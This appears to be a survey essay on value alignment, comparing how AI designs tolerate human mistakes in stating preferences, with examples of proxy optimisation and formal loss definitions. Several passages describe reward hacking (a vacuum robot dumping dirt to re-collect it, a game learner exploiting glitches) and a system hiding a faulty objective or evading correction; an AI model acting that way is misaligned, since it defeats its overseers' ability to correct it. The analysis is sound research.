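# Brittle and forgiving solutions to value alignment: how AI designs respond to human mistakes about preferences

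## Human mistakes about preferences and where they enter an AI design

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to bring about what people want. Almost every proposed solution starts from something a person supplies, such as an instruction, a scoring rule, a batch of ratings, or a record of how the person behaves. People make mistakes when they supply these, such as forgetting things, misjudging how much one good is worth relative to another, or pressing the wrong button. The same mistake can have very different results under different solutions. A solution is brittle if a small mistake can lead to a very bad outcome, and forgiving if the harm stays small or someone corrects the mistake in time.

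The difference matters most for powerful systems. The blog post *But exactly how complex and fragile?* describes the traditional argument that alignment is hard because human value is complex and fragile, so most futures that fit a slightly wrong description of what we want would be worthless. How much harm such a description does in practice depends on how the system is designed to use it.

### True, stated and revealed preferences

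Suppose someone uses a video app in the evening. When the app asks what she likes, she says documentaries, so that is her stated preference. But night after night she plays short clips that each end on a cliff-hanger, and she keeps watching until one in the morning. Her revealed preference, the one her actions suggest, is for the clips. Her true preference is what she would want the app to bring about if she made no mistake. It might be neither documentaries nor clips, but one good comedy and bed by eleven. The harm a mistake does is measured against this true preference.

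Economists make a similar distinction. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) separates the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions from "normative preferences", which represent the person's actual interests. The paper lists five things that make the two differ: passive choice (an employee keeps whatever pension option the employer pre-selected), complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. At least two of these apply to the video app, since the next clip starts by itself and the tiredness comes the next day.

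Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, report that Netflix first ran a prize competition on users' ratings of DVDs, which are stated preferences, and later found viewing behaviour more useful for its business. To show how optimising for behaviour can harm a user, they simulated a recommender that picks one video a day for her out of a thousand. Each video has five features that bear on what she enjoys and five that work as tricks, such as cliff-hangers. She is more likely to finish a video that closely matches her tastes and her weaknesses, but only the match with her tastes benefits her. A poor match leaves her worse off than if she had spent the time on something else, which the model values at zero.

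In Gorman and Armstrong's model, a recommender with full information about the user was set to maximise completed views. Users finished about 77% of its videos, and their average reward was about −2.4. With a recommender that always picked the video best suited to the user's tastes, they finished only about 46%, but their average reward was about +3. The difference of about 5.4 points is known as loss or regret, which is the value of the best available outcome minus that of the outcome the design produces, both judged by the person's true preferences. Gorman and Armstrong chose the model's constants themselves, including the worth of the user's time, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate effects on real services.

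All of this assumes that a true preference exists, which some philosophers and economists doubt. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise the habit of treating every departure from rational choice as a mistake and then reconstructing what the person would have chosen had she reasoned correctly. They argue that this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Sugden explains in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* that this inner agent would need some mode of reasoning that yields the same preferences in every context. The woman with the video app is tired at midnight and rested at breakfast, and it is not obvious that what she prefers in either state, or in some third state free of all context, is what she really wants.

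*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that some values do not share a scale. A person may have to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equal, which the paper calls a preferential gap. It cites experiments that find such gaps in real people. It also argues that people construct many preferences from reasons and values when a choice comes up, so they may have no finished ranking to be mistaken about.

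*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends the idea against the inner-agent objection and four others, including the objection that nobody could feasibly reconstruct such preferences. For the study of mistakes, the doubts seem to limit the precision of the yardstick more than its usefulness. Someone who cannot rank poverty with a vote against comfort without one can still rank both above poverty without a vote. An incomplete ranking is therefore enough to identify large losses, but it may not be enough for fine comparisons between good outcomes. Stating a loss as a single number also requires a utility function, a rule that puts all outcomes on one numerical scale, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard such functions as approximations at best.

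### Kinds of mistake

The classic mistake is to leave out part of what one wants. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer. It steals resources, spreads robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnaps test subjects. Its makers wanted it to cure cancer without doing anything bad, but they left the second condition unstated because humans take it for granted. Labeled examples can leave things out too. If people label many scenes of happy humans as good and scenes of needless suffering as bad, the simplest rule that fits the labels may reward anything human-shaped that looks happy, and a system that learned this rule might build animatronics.

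People can also identify everything that matters but weigh it badly. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a 2015 document with many contributors from the Future of Life Institute, raises the question of how a self-driving car should weigh a small risk of injuring someone against near-certain, expensive property damage. Suppose that swerving would wreck $20,000 worth of equipment, that driving on carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury, and that an engineer has to assign a dollar value to avoiding that injury. If she enters the $50 million she would, on reflection, pay to avoid it, driving on has an expected harm of $50,000, so the car swerves. If she misjudges and enters $5 million, the expected harm is $5,000 and the car drives on.

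Random slips are the mildest kind, at least in the standard treatment. A rater means to click the left-hand answer and clicks the right-hand one. AI researchers usually describe this with a formula called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person makes choice $c$ rises with its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses what she prefers. At zero she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ approaches infinity, her probability of picking the best option approaches 1. With $\beta = 1$ and two options whose utilities differ by 1, she picks the worse one about 27% of the time. If they differ by 3, she does so about 5% of the time. These mistakes are rarer when the difference in utility is larger, and because they aren't systematically biased, enough repeated choices will show which option she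 prefers. The formula is an example of a human model, which is a system's assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on her preferences.

Real people depart from this model in systematic ways, so their errors do not average out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name framing effects, anchoring, loss aversion (a loss weighs more than an equal gain) and the misjudgement of very high and very low probabilities. If a rater always prefers the longer of two answers because length looks like effort, ten thousand more ratings will only reinforce the system's inference that longer answers are better.

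False beliefs are a different kind of mistake, because the preferences behind the choice may be sound. If a driver takes the coast road because he wrongly believes the tunnel is closed, his choice doesn't show which route he prefers. People can also have false beliefs about the system itself. They give human assistants short instructions because they expect the assistants to fill in the rest. Someone who gives the same instructions to a very literal machine wrongly expects it to do the same.

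### From human input to outcome

The harm from a mistake appears further along in the process than the point where a person makes it. The 2015 survey repeats a simple example from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner wants a clean floor and asks the robot to clean up as much dirt as possible. She does not say that the dirt should stay off the floor afterwards, and it has not occurred to her that the robot could put it back. Her mistake is partly an omission and partly a false belief about the robot.

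A programmer or a learning algorithm then turns the request into a reward function, a rule that scores each step or outcome and whose score the system tries to maximize. For example, the robot might get one point for every gram of dirt it collects. The robot then pursues a proxy, the number of grams collected, instead of a clean floor. A good human model could reduce the mistake at this stage, since people who talk about dirt generally care about floors. A bad one, which takes the owner's words as a complete statement of her values, passes the mistake on and treats her words as more definitive than she meant them to be.

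New errors can also start here, even when users make no mistake about their own preferences. Gorman and Armstrong describe an experiment on hyperlinks that found "negative engagement", clicks that people made because they could not find what they were looking for. A designer who read those clicks as a sign of satisfaction would mistake the users' preferences. This error is a misspecification, a difference between an assumption in the design and the truth. Mathematical proof cannot catch a wrong objective. It can show that the robot meets its specification, but, as the survey observes, nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check the specification against.

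Next the robot chooses its actions. Suppose there are 100 grams of dirt on the floor. If the robot can only drive and suck, its highest-scoring plan is to collect all 100 grams, which leaves the floor clean, so the owner's mistake does no harm. If the robot can also empty its container onto the floor, it can dump the 100 grams and collect them again for a score of 200, and repeat this to raise its score without limit. The request, the reward function and the mistake are the same in both cases, but in the second the owner loses the whole value of a clean floor.

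Capability enters at that step, and it often works against the user. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 MIRI agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes a program that learns video games by maximising its score. If it finds a glitch that yields very high scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the features of the game that its programmers care about. A more capable learner finds more glitches, so it may be less likely to win as intended. Something similar happened in the simulated video recommender. Of the versions that optimised for completed views, the one that began with information about only the user's tastes did the least harm, but it served her worse as it learned her weaknesses.

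The last chance to catch the mistake comes when people see the outcome. If the owner hears the robot going round in circles, sees the heap of dust and switches the robot off, she has lost only an afternoon. This works only if she notices in time, the damage is reversible, and the machine lets her intervene. Taylor and colleagues doubt that the last condition holds by default for advanced systems. Programmers who learn that an objective is faulty will want to repair it. A system that can represent this fact has an incentive to hide the fault, because its current objective would be poorly met after the repair. Researchers call a system corrigible if it helps, or at least does not hinder, people who try to correct it.

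### Classes of design

Here, a design is a rule that turns human input into behaviour. The main classes of design differ in at what point in that process they try to deal with human mistakes.

- Some designs maximise an objective that a person has written down, so any error in the text goes straight into the choice of actions.
- Others infer an objective from instructions, ratings or behaviour and then maximise that, which puts most of the weight on the human model.
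- Designs that limit optimisation stop when the goal is "pretty well achieved", in the words of Taylor and colleagues, and do not hunt for the highest possible score.
- Deferring designs treat the person's wishes as uncertain, and let her answer questions, approve an action, veto it or switch the system off.
- Designs that accept later correction assume that the first objective will be wrong somewhere and keep it open to repair.

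One system can combine several of these. A robot might infer what its owner wants, ask about the unclear parts and still have an off switch.

### Where the question came from

In MIRI's 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein separated two research problems: getting the right goals into a system (value specification) and building systems so that "the inevitable human errors do not lead to catastrophe" (error tolerance). They wanted both, since a system that tolerates errors well may still pursue the wrong goals.

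Taylor and colleagues sorted eight research areas under the same two headings and conceded that the line between them can blur. Their example is a system that plans a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. They would accept a plan to rent computers for a broad search through possible remedies, but reject one that multiplies robotic laboratories and damages the biosphere. Successfully writing "without doing anything drastic" into the objective would be value specification. A system built to avoid drastic plans, whatever the objective left out, would be error-tolerant, though the project's owner might see no difference between the two.

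They also consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system failing to discover a certain fact or come up with a certain strategy. The vacuum cleaner that cannot empty its own container is one example, because it behaves well only until someone adds that action.

The 2015 survey, published between the two agendas, came closest to asking for a measurement. Its list of technical problems for machine ethics includes the question "How can we best estimate the loss implications of errors in learned ethical content?" The survey gives no method for answering it. Answering it would require estimating the size of an error, the value lost through the resulting behaviour, and how that loss grows with the size of the error.

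## Defining brittle and forgiving

Researchers do not seem to have agreed on a formal definition of "brittle" and "forgiving" as a pair. The definition used here combines parts that several authors have supplied.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe a railway junction where two trains are approaching and an AI system controls two switches. People would most like both trains to go straight, an outcome they value at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If only the second train turns, it loses some time and the outcome is worth 0.7. If only the first train turns, the outcome is worth 0.4. If both turn, they crash, which is worth 0. The system's own table of these values is correct except that it puts the crash at 1.0. A maximiser, a design that picks the outcome with the highest score under its objective, therefore crashes the trains. In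 the paper the wrong entry comes from imperfect training, but a data-entry mistake could also cause it.

### The definition

Let $h$ be the input a person would give if she made no mistake. A mistake $m$ turns it into $m(h)$, the design $D$ turns that into an outcome, and $u$ gives the outcome's value by her true preferences. The loss, or shortfall from the best available outcome, is

$$L(D,m) = \max_o u(o) - u\big(D(m(h))\big)$$

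For the clerk's slip it is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9.

Now pick a class of mistakes $M$ and a way of measuring a mistake's size, $s(m)$. The design is forgiving for $M$, up to size $e$ and with bound $d$, if

$$L(D,m) \le d \quad \text{for every } m \in M \text{ with } s(m) \le e$$

A design is brittle for $M$ if mistakes in $M$ can cause some fixed, large loss however small $e$ is. With finitely many outcomes, mistakes can't shrink forever, so "however small" means the smallest possible mistake, such as one wrong entry in a table. Many designs are neither brittle nor usefully forgiving, because their loss grows steadily with the mistake and soon exceeds any bound people would accept.

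The loss term is ordinary regret. The limit on size resembles what Cross and colleagues call a proxy condition, a test that a system's values must pass before its makers switch it on. Testing a design against one class of error at a time is an idea from jimrandomh (2011), in *Value Stability and Aggregation*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He assumes that designers will divide human values into fragments and recombine them, and he lists five ways a fragment can go wrong:

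- deletion, where the system forgets a value or a possible outcome;
- insertion, where it counts something that does not exist or does not matter;
- divergence, where one fragment's score is far larger than anyone expected;
- noise, a random error on every score;
- scaling, where a value applies a very different number of times than its author had in mind.

Deletion is another name for the omission mistake, and noise covers random slips. None of these papers states the full definition given here.

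### Fragile values or fragile processes

The traditional claim in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* treats fragility as a property of human values. There is a good argument that this misplaces the fragility, because a description of what people want has no effect until someone uses it. The claim relies on the unstated assumption that someone gives the description to a powerful maximiser and lets it run.

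Bank transfers show why the step matters. International account numbers contain two check digits, and a bank that verifies them will catch any single wrong digit and refuse the payment. A bank that skips the check may send the money to a stranger. The customer's typing error and the length of the number are the same in both cases, so the brittleness against typing errors lies in the second bank's procedure, not in the account number.

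Likewise, a system at the junction that asked the signaller before using any setting for the first time could work from the clerk's faulty table without causing a crash.

Defenders of the older phrasing can reply that values are worth asking about separately from machines, because one answer could then apply to many scenarios. They would ask which changes to a description of values make its highest-scoring outcome terrible. That question is sensible, but it still assumes that a system will look for the highest-scoring outcome, and some designs don't.

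Cross and colleagues find that people who regard many outcomes as perfect leave more room for error than people who are hard to please. A wrong objective also does little harm if the system can only change things its owner hardly cares about. So whether a design is brittle depends on its setting, the class of mistakes it faces, and the values of the people it serves. Unless they specify all three, two people can disagree about brittleness without disagreeing about any fact.

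### How large is a mistake?

Cross and colleagues measure the size of a mistake as a disagreement rate, the share of entries that are wrong. The clerk got one entry in four wrong, so his mistake has size 0.25. A yard with twenty switches has just over a million settings, so a single wrong entry has a size of about one in a million. If that entry gives a crash the top score, the maximiser still crashes the trains, which makes it as brittle as a design can be by this measure.

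The same maximiser is forgiving if we measure the size of a mistake by the largest error in any entry. The clerk was off by 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the largest mistake possible, so by this measure the crash is no evidence of brittleness. If every entry is instead within $e$ of the truth, the option the maximiser picks may be worth up to $e$ less than its score, and the best option may be worth up to $e$ more than its score. Since the picked option scores at least as high as the best one, the loss is at most $2e$. With errors of up to 0.1, for example, the clerk might write 0.8 for both trains going straight and 0.8 for the second train turning. The system could then break the tie the wrong way and lose 0.2, which is the most it can lose with errors of that size.

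This bound applies to a single decision. If a system collects a slightly wrong reward at each step, the errors add up, and after a thousand steps the bound grows to $2000e$.

People who argue about fragility often measure errors differently without noticing. jimrandomh's main example is HapMax, an imaginary system that maximises everyone's total happiness minus their pain. It meets a "utility monster", a creature invented by the philosopher Robert Nozick, which enjoys eating people so much that feeding them to it raises the total. jimrandomh counts the wrong entries, and calls HapMax unstable because one person's score, out of billions, determines the result. PhilGoetz looks at how wrong the entry is, and objects in the comments under the post that so extreme a creature is a large disturbance, so a drastic effect is to be expected. PhilGoetz would keep the word "unstable" for systems that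 a slight change can upset.

The size of a human mistake can be measured by the effort and attention needed to avoid it or by how far off the resulting number is, and neither is obviously the natural measure. An engineer who enters $5 million instead of $50 million as the value of avoiding an injury has left out one keystroke but is off by a factor of ten. For predicting which mistakes people will make, effort and attention seem the better guide, so her slip should count as small. However, mathematical results are easier to get for errors of limited magnitude, and a guarantee of that kind may not cover her mistake.

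### Worst case or average

The definition above uses the worst mistake of a given size. Suppose the clerk replaces one randomly chosen entry with a random number between 0 and 1. The worst outcome is still a crash, with a loss of 0.9, but it happens only if he changes one particular entry to a number above 0.9, which has a 2.5% chance. The average loss over all his possible mistakes is only 0.075. A railway that cares about average delays would call the system fairly forgiving, but passengers worried about a crash might not.

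Cross and colleagues state that their results concern the worst case. They prove that catastrophic objectives can pass the proxy condition, but they do not estimate how likely training is to produce such an objective. To estimate this, they would need a probability distribution over the objectives that training might produce. They consider one that favours simple objectives, since there is evidence that machine learning has this bias, but the probability of any particular objective then depends heavily on the formal language used to measure simplicity.

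The worst case is sometimes only a theoretical concern, but it can matter in practice because a maximiser picks the option with the highest score, which is more likely to be overrated than an option picked at random. Suppose a large yard has one good setting worth 0.9 and a thousand settings that cause crashes. The clerk garbles each crash entry with a probability of 1%, again writing a random number between 0 and 1. About 99% of his table is right, but the chance that at least one crash outscores the good setting is about 63%. High average accuracy can quickly become less reassuring as the number of options grows.

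### Slopes and cliffs

When a one-in-a-thousand risk of injury is weighed against $20,000 of equipment, the engineer's car swerves as long as the value she enters for avoiding the injury is above $20 million. The true value is $50 million, but she could enter $45 million, $35 million or $21 million and lose nothing. If she enters $19 million, the car drives on, and the expected loss jumps from zero to $30,000. A tester who tried a few values near $50 million would see no effect.

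Across many such decisions, the average loss rises gradually with the size of the mistake instead of jumping at a threshold. Suppose the cost of swerving in each decision is equally likely to be any amount between zero and $100,000. The average loss per decision is then $125 if the entry is 10% too low, $500 if it is 20% too low, and $2,000 if it is 40% too low, so doubling the mistake quadruples the loss.

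In a letter to *Nature* titled *'Antifragility' as a mathematical idea*, Nassim Taleb, who writes about risk, defines fragility as "an accelerating sensitivity to a harmful stressor". The car's losses fit that description. When losses accelerate, errors that vary do more harm than steady errors with the same average. An engineer whose error alternates between zero and 40% loses $1,000 per decision on average, twice as much as a colleague who is always 20% out. Taleb adds that one can detect fragility without predicting rare events, by checking whether harm accelerates. This check would work for the slope, but a few trial values near $50 million would miss the cliff.

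Fragility in this sense differs from brittleness. An accelerating curve can be almost flat near zero, so the fleet of cars is fragile by Taleb's definition but very forgiving of small errors. In *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, Taleb and Douady define fragility as harm from variability beyond a preset threshold. This definition is closer to the bound $d$. An operator who can accept losses of $1,000 per decision need not worry until the engineer's entry is about 28% too low.

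### Loss compared with what?

So far, every loss has been a shortfall from the best outcome. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that the best outcome is the wrong reference value for studying disasters, because an AI system can fall well short of it and still leave people better off than they would be without the system. To see how much the reference value matters at the junction, suppose that without the AI system a cautious signaller always makes the second train turn, and that people count anything worth less than 0.1 as a catastrophe.

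| Trains that turn | Value to people | Loss from the best | Change from the status quo | Catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 | 0 | +0.2 | No |
| Second only | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | No |
| First only | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | No |
| Both | 0.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | Yes |

If a mistake leads the system to turn only the first train, it loses more than half of the available value and leaves things somewhat worse than before, but it causes no catastrophe. Someone who only wants to rule out crashes would call the system forgiving.

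Marklund and colleagues also reject the worst possible outcome as a reference point, because a capable and malicious system would bring that about, while the usual fear is of a system that does damage while pursuing something else. They compare such damage to what happens when people cut down a rainforest. The animals suffer badly, but arguably much less than if people had set out to torture them.

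They propose two other reference values. Baseline value, $V^{\emptyset}$, is what people get if nobody deploys the system. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below it, which makes the robot detrimental but hardly catastrophic, so the definition also needs a sense of scale. Orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, supplies this. It is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, the course of events must be statistically independent of their preferences and must come from the simplest probability distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance $V$ is then $\eta$-catastrophic, for a degree $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

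$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

At $\eta = 1$ the system has undone everything that made the world better for people than an arbitrary one.

The paper's example is a 48-by-48 grid with one spot that people like and one that they want to avoid. Orthogonal value is zero because a path chosen without regard to either spot does as much good as harm on average. Baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good position people have already reached and 3.7 from the progress they would make unaided. A system that scores 3.9 has destroyed half of that baseline value. One that scores 8.5 has done some good, although it may have fallen short of the best possible score, which cannot exceed 10.

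The computer game Minecraft gives a more intuitive example, in which a player spends a long time building a city out of blocks. With a billion cells and 440 kinds of block, a program that makes every arrangement equally likely needs only 12 symbols, by the paper's count. Any program that specifies a park or a house would need more. A world generated by the 12-symbol program almost certainly has no city, so the player loses everything she built. It almost certainly has no giant spiders either, and their presence would be the worst case for a player with a phobia.

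This argument is informal, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, and it depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the player's ideal city has the shortest program, though the researchers regard such languages as pathological. Their definition is meant for catastrophes, but it can overlook a rare one because their measure averages over the designer's uncertainty. If a design has a 99% chance of scoring 8.5 and a 1% chance of destroying everything and scoring zero, its average is about 8.4, well above the baseline.

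Measuring from the status quo also misses some failures. A smoke alarm that never sounds leaves the house exactly as it would have been without an alarm, so by that measure its failure counts as no loss. Loss from the best outcome still seems the better default for comparing designs on human mistakes, because it includes such failures. A separate catastrophe line is also useful, since a bound of $d = 0.5$ at the junction permits long delays but rules out the crash.

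### Breakdown points and Lipschitz bounds

Statisticians measure how much bad data an estimate can tolerate by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace with arbitrary values to push the estimate any distance off. Suppose five raters score an answer 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, so that the mean and median are both 7. If the last rater types 800 instead of 8, the mean rises to 165.4 and the median stays at 7. One extreme value can shift the mean arbitrarily far, however many values there are, so the mean's breakdown point approaches zero as the data grow. The median's breakdown point is about one half.

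HapMax fails for the same reason as the mean. jimrandomh blames its method of simply adding fragments together, and suggests looking for ways to combine them that no single fragment can dominate. One of his candidates gives each moral rule a veto and shuts the system down if the rules forbid every option. He concedes that this fails in emergencies where every option is objectionable and there is no time to call a human. In the comments, Will_Sawin suggests taking moderate scores roughly at face value and discounting extreme ones, on the grounds that an extreme score is more likely to be a bug.

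These rules can lead a system to accept a certain loss. Suppose a system scores outcomes by the median of three fragments. The first outcome gets 9, 0 and 0, and the second gets 0, 0 and 9, so both have a median of zero. A coin toss between them has expected scores of 4.5, 0 and 4.5, with a median of 4.5. The system would give up 4 points for the coin toss, even though it knows that either result will have a median of zero. Adding the scores avoids this problem, and jimrandomh accepts that only linear rules protect against a "Dutch book", a set of bets that look acceptable one by one but together guarantee a loss. He thinks that protection against bugs may matter more.

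A high breakdown point also doesn't protect against errors that most or all raters share. If all five raters prefer long answers, the median has the same bias. If four raters miss that a recipe is poisonous and the fifth gives it −1000, taking the median discards the only rating that accounts for the poison.

A Lipschitz bound covers a different weakness. It limits how fast the loss can grow:

$$L(D,m) \le k \cdot s(m)$$

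for some constant $k$ and every mistake in the class. The maximiser with errors of at most $e$ in each entry satisfies such a bound with $k = 2$. If a design loses something even on perfect input, as a deliberately cautious one may, that amount has to go on the right-hand side as well. Similar bounds exist for some systems that infer a goal from behaviour.

The two tools can give opposite results for the same calculation. The mean easily passes the Lipschitz test, because if every rater is at most half a point off, the mean is too, but a single wild entry can ruin it. A Lipschitz bound also doesn't guarantee that the loss grows gently. The engineer's loss jumps to $30,000, but only after her entry is 60% too low, so it satisfies a bound of $500 per percentage point of error. The maximiser with one wrong entry has no useful constant, because as the yard grows, the disagreement rate goes to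 zero while the loss stays at 0.9.

### What forgiveness is not

The bound $d$ should hold for all the preferences a design might have to serve. Otherwise a design could qualify as forgiving by ignoring people, which is the easiest way to be unaffected by their mistakes. If we weld the junction's switches so that the second train always turns, the loss is 0.2 whatever the clerk types. But when the turning track is under repair and people want something else, the welded switches send a train into the roadworks. A design that ignores its input will therefore fail the requirement unless $d$ is very large. A system that shuts down at the first sign of doubt has the same problem. It never does anything terrible, but its loss is everything it could have achieved.

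Forgiveness also differs from security. A clerk's mistakes follow his habits, and most are harmless, but an attacker looks for the worst input and tries again if the first attempt fails. A design that is forgiving only on average therefore offers little protection against an attacker. The two goals sometimes conflict, as when a login page accepts a password with one wrong letter, which forgives typing errors but also makes passwords easier to guess.

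Stability of goals over time is a third property, which people confuse with forgiveness because they call both "stable". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, commented that the HapMax example had nothing to do with instability, since HapMax is undesirable by our preferences and not by its own. jimrandomh replied that Yudkowsky seemed to be thinking of stability under self-modification, meaning whether a system that can rewrite itself keeps its goals. jimrandomh was asking whether a bug in one part of a system drastically alters the whole. A system can be stable in Yudkowsky's sense while pursuing the clerk's faulty table for ever, and that stability makes the mistake harder to fix.

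### Tolerating a mistake and recovering from it

There are two ways for a loss to stay small. A design can tolerate the mistake, so that little goes wrong even if nobody ever notices it. Or things can go wrong until someone notices and corrects them. In the second case, time enters the calculation. If the mistake costs $\ell$ a day, someone corrects it after $T$ days, and $C$ is the damage that no correction can reverse, the total loss is

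$$\ell T + C$$

Which of two systems is more forgiving can depend on the period over which their losses are measured. Suppose one system loses 1 point a day through a fault too small for anyone to see, and another loses 30 points a day until its owner stops it after three days. Neither does lasting damage. The second system has lost more after a week, by 90 points to 7, but the first has lost more after a year, by 365 points to 90. Smaller faults may last longer because people are slower to notice them.

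Recovery helps little where $C$ is large, as it is when two trains collide. Recovery also depends on the system's behaviour. Cross and colleagues worry that a superintelligent maximiser could run away before anyone saw a sign of misalignment, and that it might try to get around a correction once its makers discovered the fault. Such a system may work to lengthen $T$, so $T$ does not depend only on how quickly people notice the fault.

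## Maximising a slightly wrong objective

Yudkowsky's blog post *Value is Fragile* (2009) makes the best-known argument that a small mistake can ruin everything. It concludes that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to judge and revise their morals.

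### The argument from missing values

Yudkowsky doesn't number his premises, but the argument seems to need four:

1. Human values have many parts, and losing certain single parts would make the future almost worthless.
2. If an objective leaves a part out, a system that pursues the objective has no reason to protect that part.
3. Strong optimisation pushes the neglected part to an extreme, because any gain on the objective, however tiny, justifies any sacrifice of something that doesn't count.
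4. The missing part will not come back by itself.

Yudkowsky supports his claim about leaving out single parts of our values with three imagined minds. One shares almost all our values but lacks boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care what those feelings are about, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He admits that he is not sure this last mind is possible. In a companion post, *In Praise of Boredom*, he says that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would eliminate most of the future's expected value, though he doesn't claim this about every part of our values.

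Not every reader shared his intuitions about these thought experiments. One commenter did not accept the example of the endlessly repeated experience. Another questioned whether the parts matter at all, using the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Deep Blue judged positions with a function of about 8,000 parts, but someone who lost all of them could build a replacement by knowing only that the aim is to win at chess. On this view, human values may also be implementation details of some simpler aim. A third commenter replied that if Deep Blue had valued those 8,000 parts for their own sake, losing them would have been a disaster for it, whatever its programmers wanted. If people value friendship and novelty for their own sake, there is no simpler aim from which to rebuild them.

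Yudkowsky argues that intelligence alone would not lead a system to avoid endless repetition, because human boredom is one particular algorithm that evolution happened to produce. Most maximisers would explore just long enough to find a good option, then exploit it repeatedly. A system without boredom would have no reason to add it to its objective, since the change would not help it achieve its current objective.

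The premise about extremes needs more support than the post gives it. A thermostat ignores the paintings on the wall without harming them. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Sven Neth, 2026) quotes a more careful claim by Stuart Russell, that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often set the others to extreme values. Neglect does harm when the neglected thing uses up something the system could use to pursue its objective, and nothing opposes the system. One of Yudkowsky's commenters agreed that relentless optimisation of an imprecise objective would probably produce a dull universe, but thought this could only happen if a single system gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everything else.

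### A model of the missing attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the competition for resources explicitly. A state of the world is a list of attributes, such as happiness and beauty. More of each attribute is better, and each has a lower bound. Raising any attribute takes more resources, and the system can only reach states that a fixed supply of resources allows. True utility depends on all the attributes, but the proxy depends on only some.

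Under these assumptions, a system that settles on the state with the highest proxy score has driven every omitted attribute to its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were still above its bound, the system could lower it slightly, which would free resources without changing the proxy score. It could then use those resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts, raising the score, so the score could not have been at its maximum.

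Neth gives a small example. Let $x$ be happiness and $y$ beauty, with true utility $x + y$, neither attribute below zero, and the budget

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The best state that the resources allow has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. Suppose a system starts with 3 of each, a total of 6, and its proxy counts only happiness. If it uses up the spare resources first, it can raise happiness to about 3.6 without reducing beauty, and the total rises to 6.6. After that, each gain in happiness reduces beauty. When happiness reaches 4, beauty has fallen to 2 and the total is back at 6. Gaining the last quarter point of happiness eliminates the remaining 2 points of beauty, and the total ends at about 4.25. Someone who watched only the beginning would think that the proxy worked well.

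The outcome is much worse if beauty can go below zero. With a lower bound of −10, the system would reduce beauty to that bound to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and the total would end at about −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a general condition under which maximising any incomplete proxy brings true utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

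The condition, called compactness, is roughly that true utility can't stay above a fixed level if one attribute is lowered indefinitely to raise others. It holds in the example because each extra unit of happiness takes more of the budget than the last. It fails if the budget is $x + y \le 5$, true utility is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$. Then each unit of $x$ given up allows one more unit of $y$, which is worth twice as much to people. The trade always raises true utility, so maximising the incomplete proxy leads to the best state within the budget.

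Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. First, it doesn't guarantee harm when the lower bounds are high. If the system in the example starts with 2 of each attribute instead of 3, it still ends at 4.25, which is slightly better than the 4 it started with. Second, compactness rules out any utility function with a floor, and proxies can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

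He proposes two conditions that fit the argument better. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best state, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. A system that maximises the proxy then misses the best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its lower bound today, and every reachable state where that attribute is at its bound is worse than today's. The system then eventually leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. For example, a university department that maximises its publication count may do more good research at first. But if it ends up publishing many versions of the same paper, no number of publications can make up for the lost significance.

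The two conditions correspond to two ways of measuring loss. The system in the example ends about 2.4 short of the best feasible state, wherever it starts. Compared with its starting point, it loses 1.75 if it starts with 3 of each attribute and gains 0.25 if it starts with 2 of each. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states, which may be incomplete, so many of the doubts about whether people's true preferences fit on a numerical scale don't affect it.

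Both conditions seem plausible for many things people care about, but the model is abstract. Its results describe the eventual outcome of maximisation, not how quickly it arrives, so a system that stops early may do no harm. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), reviewers were mostly positive but questioned how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

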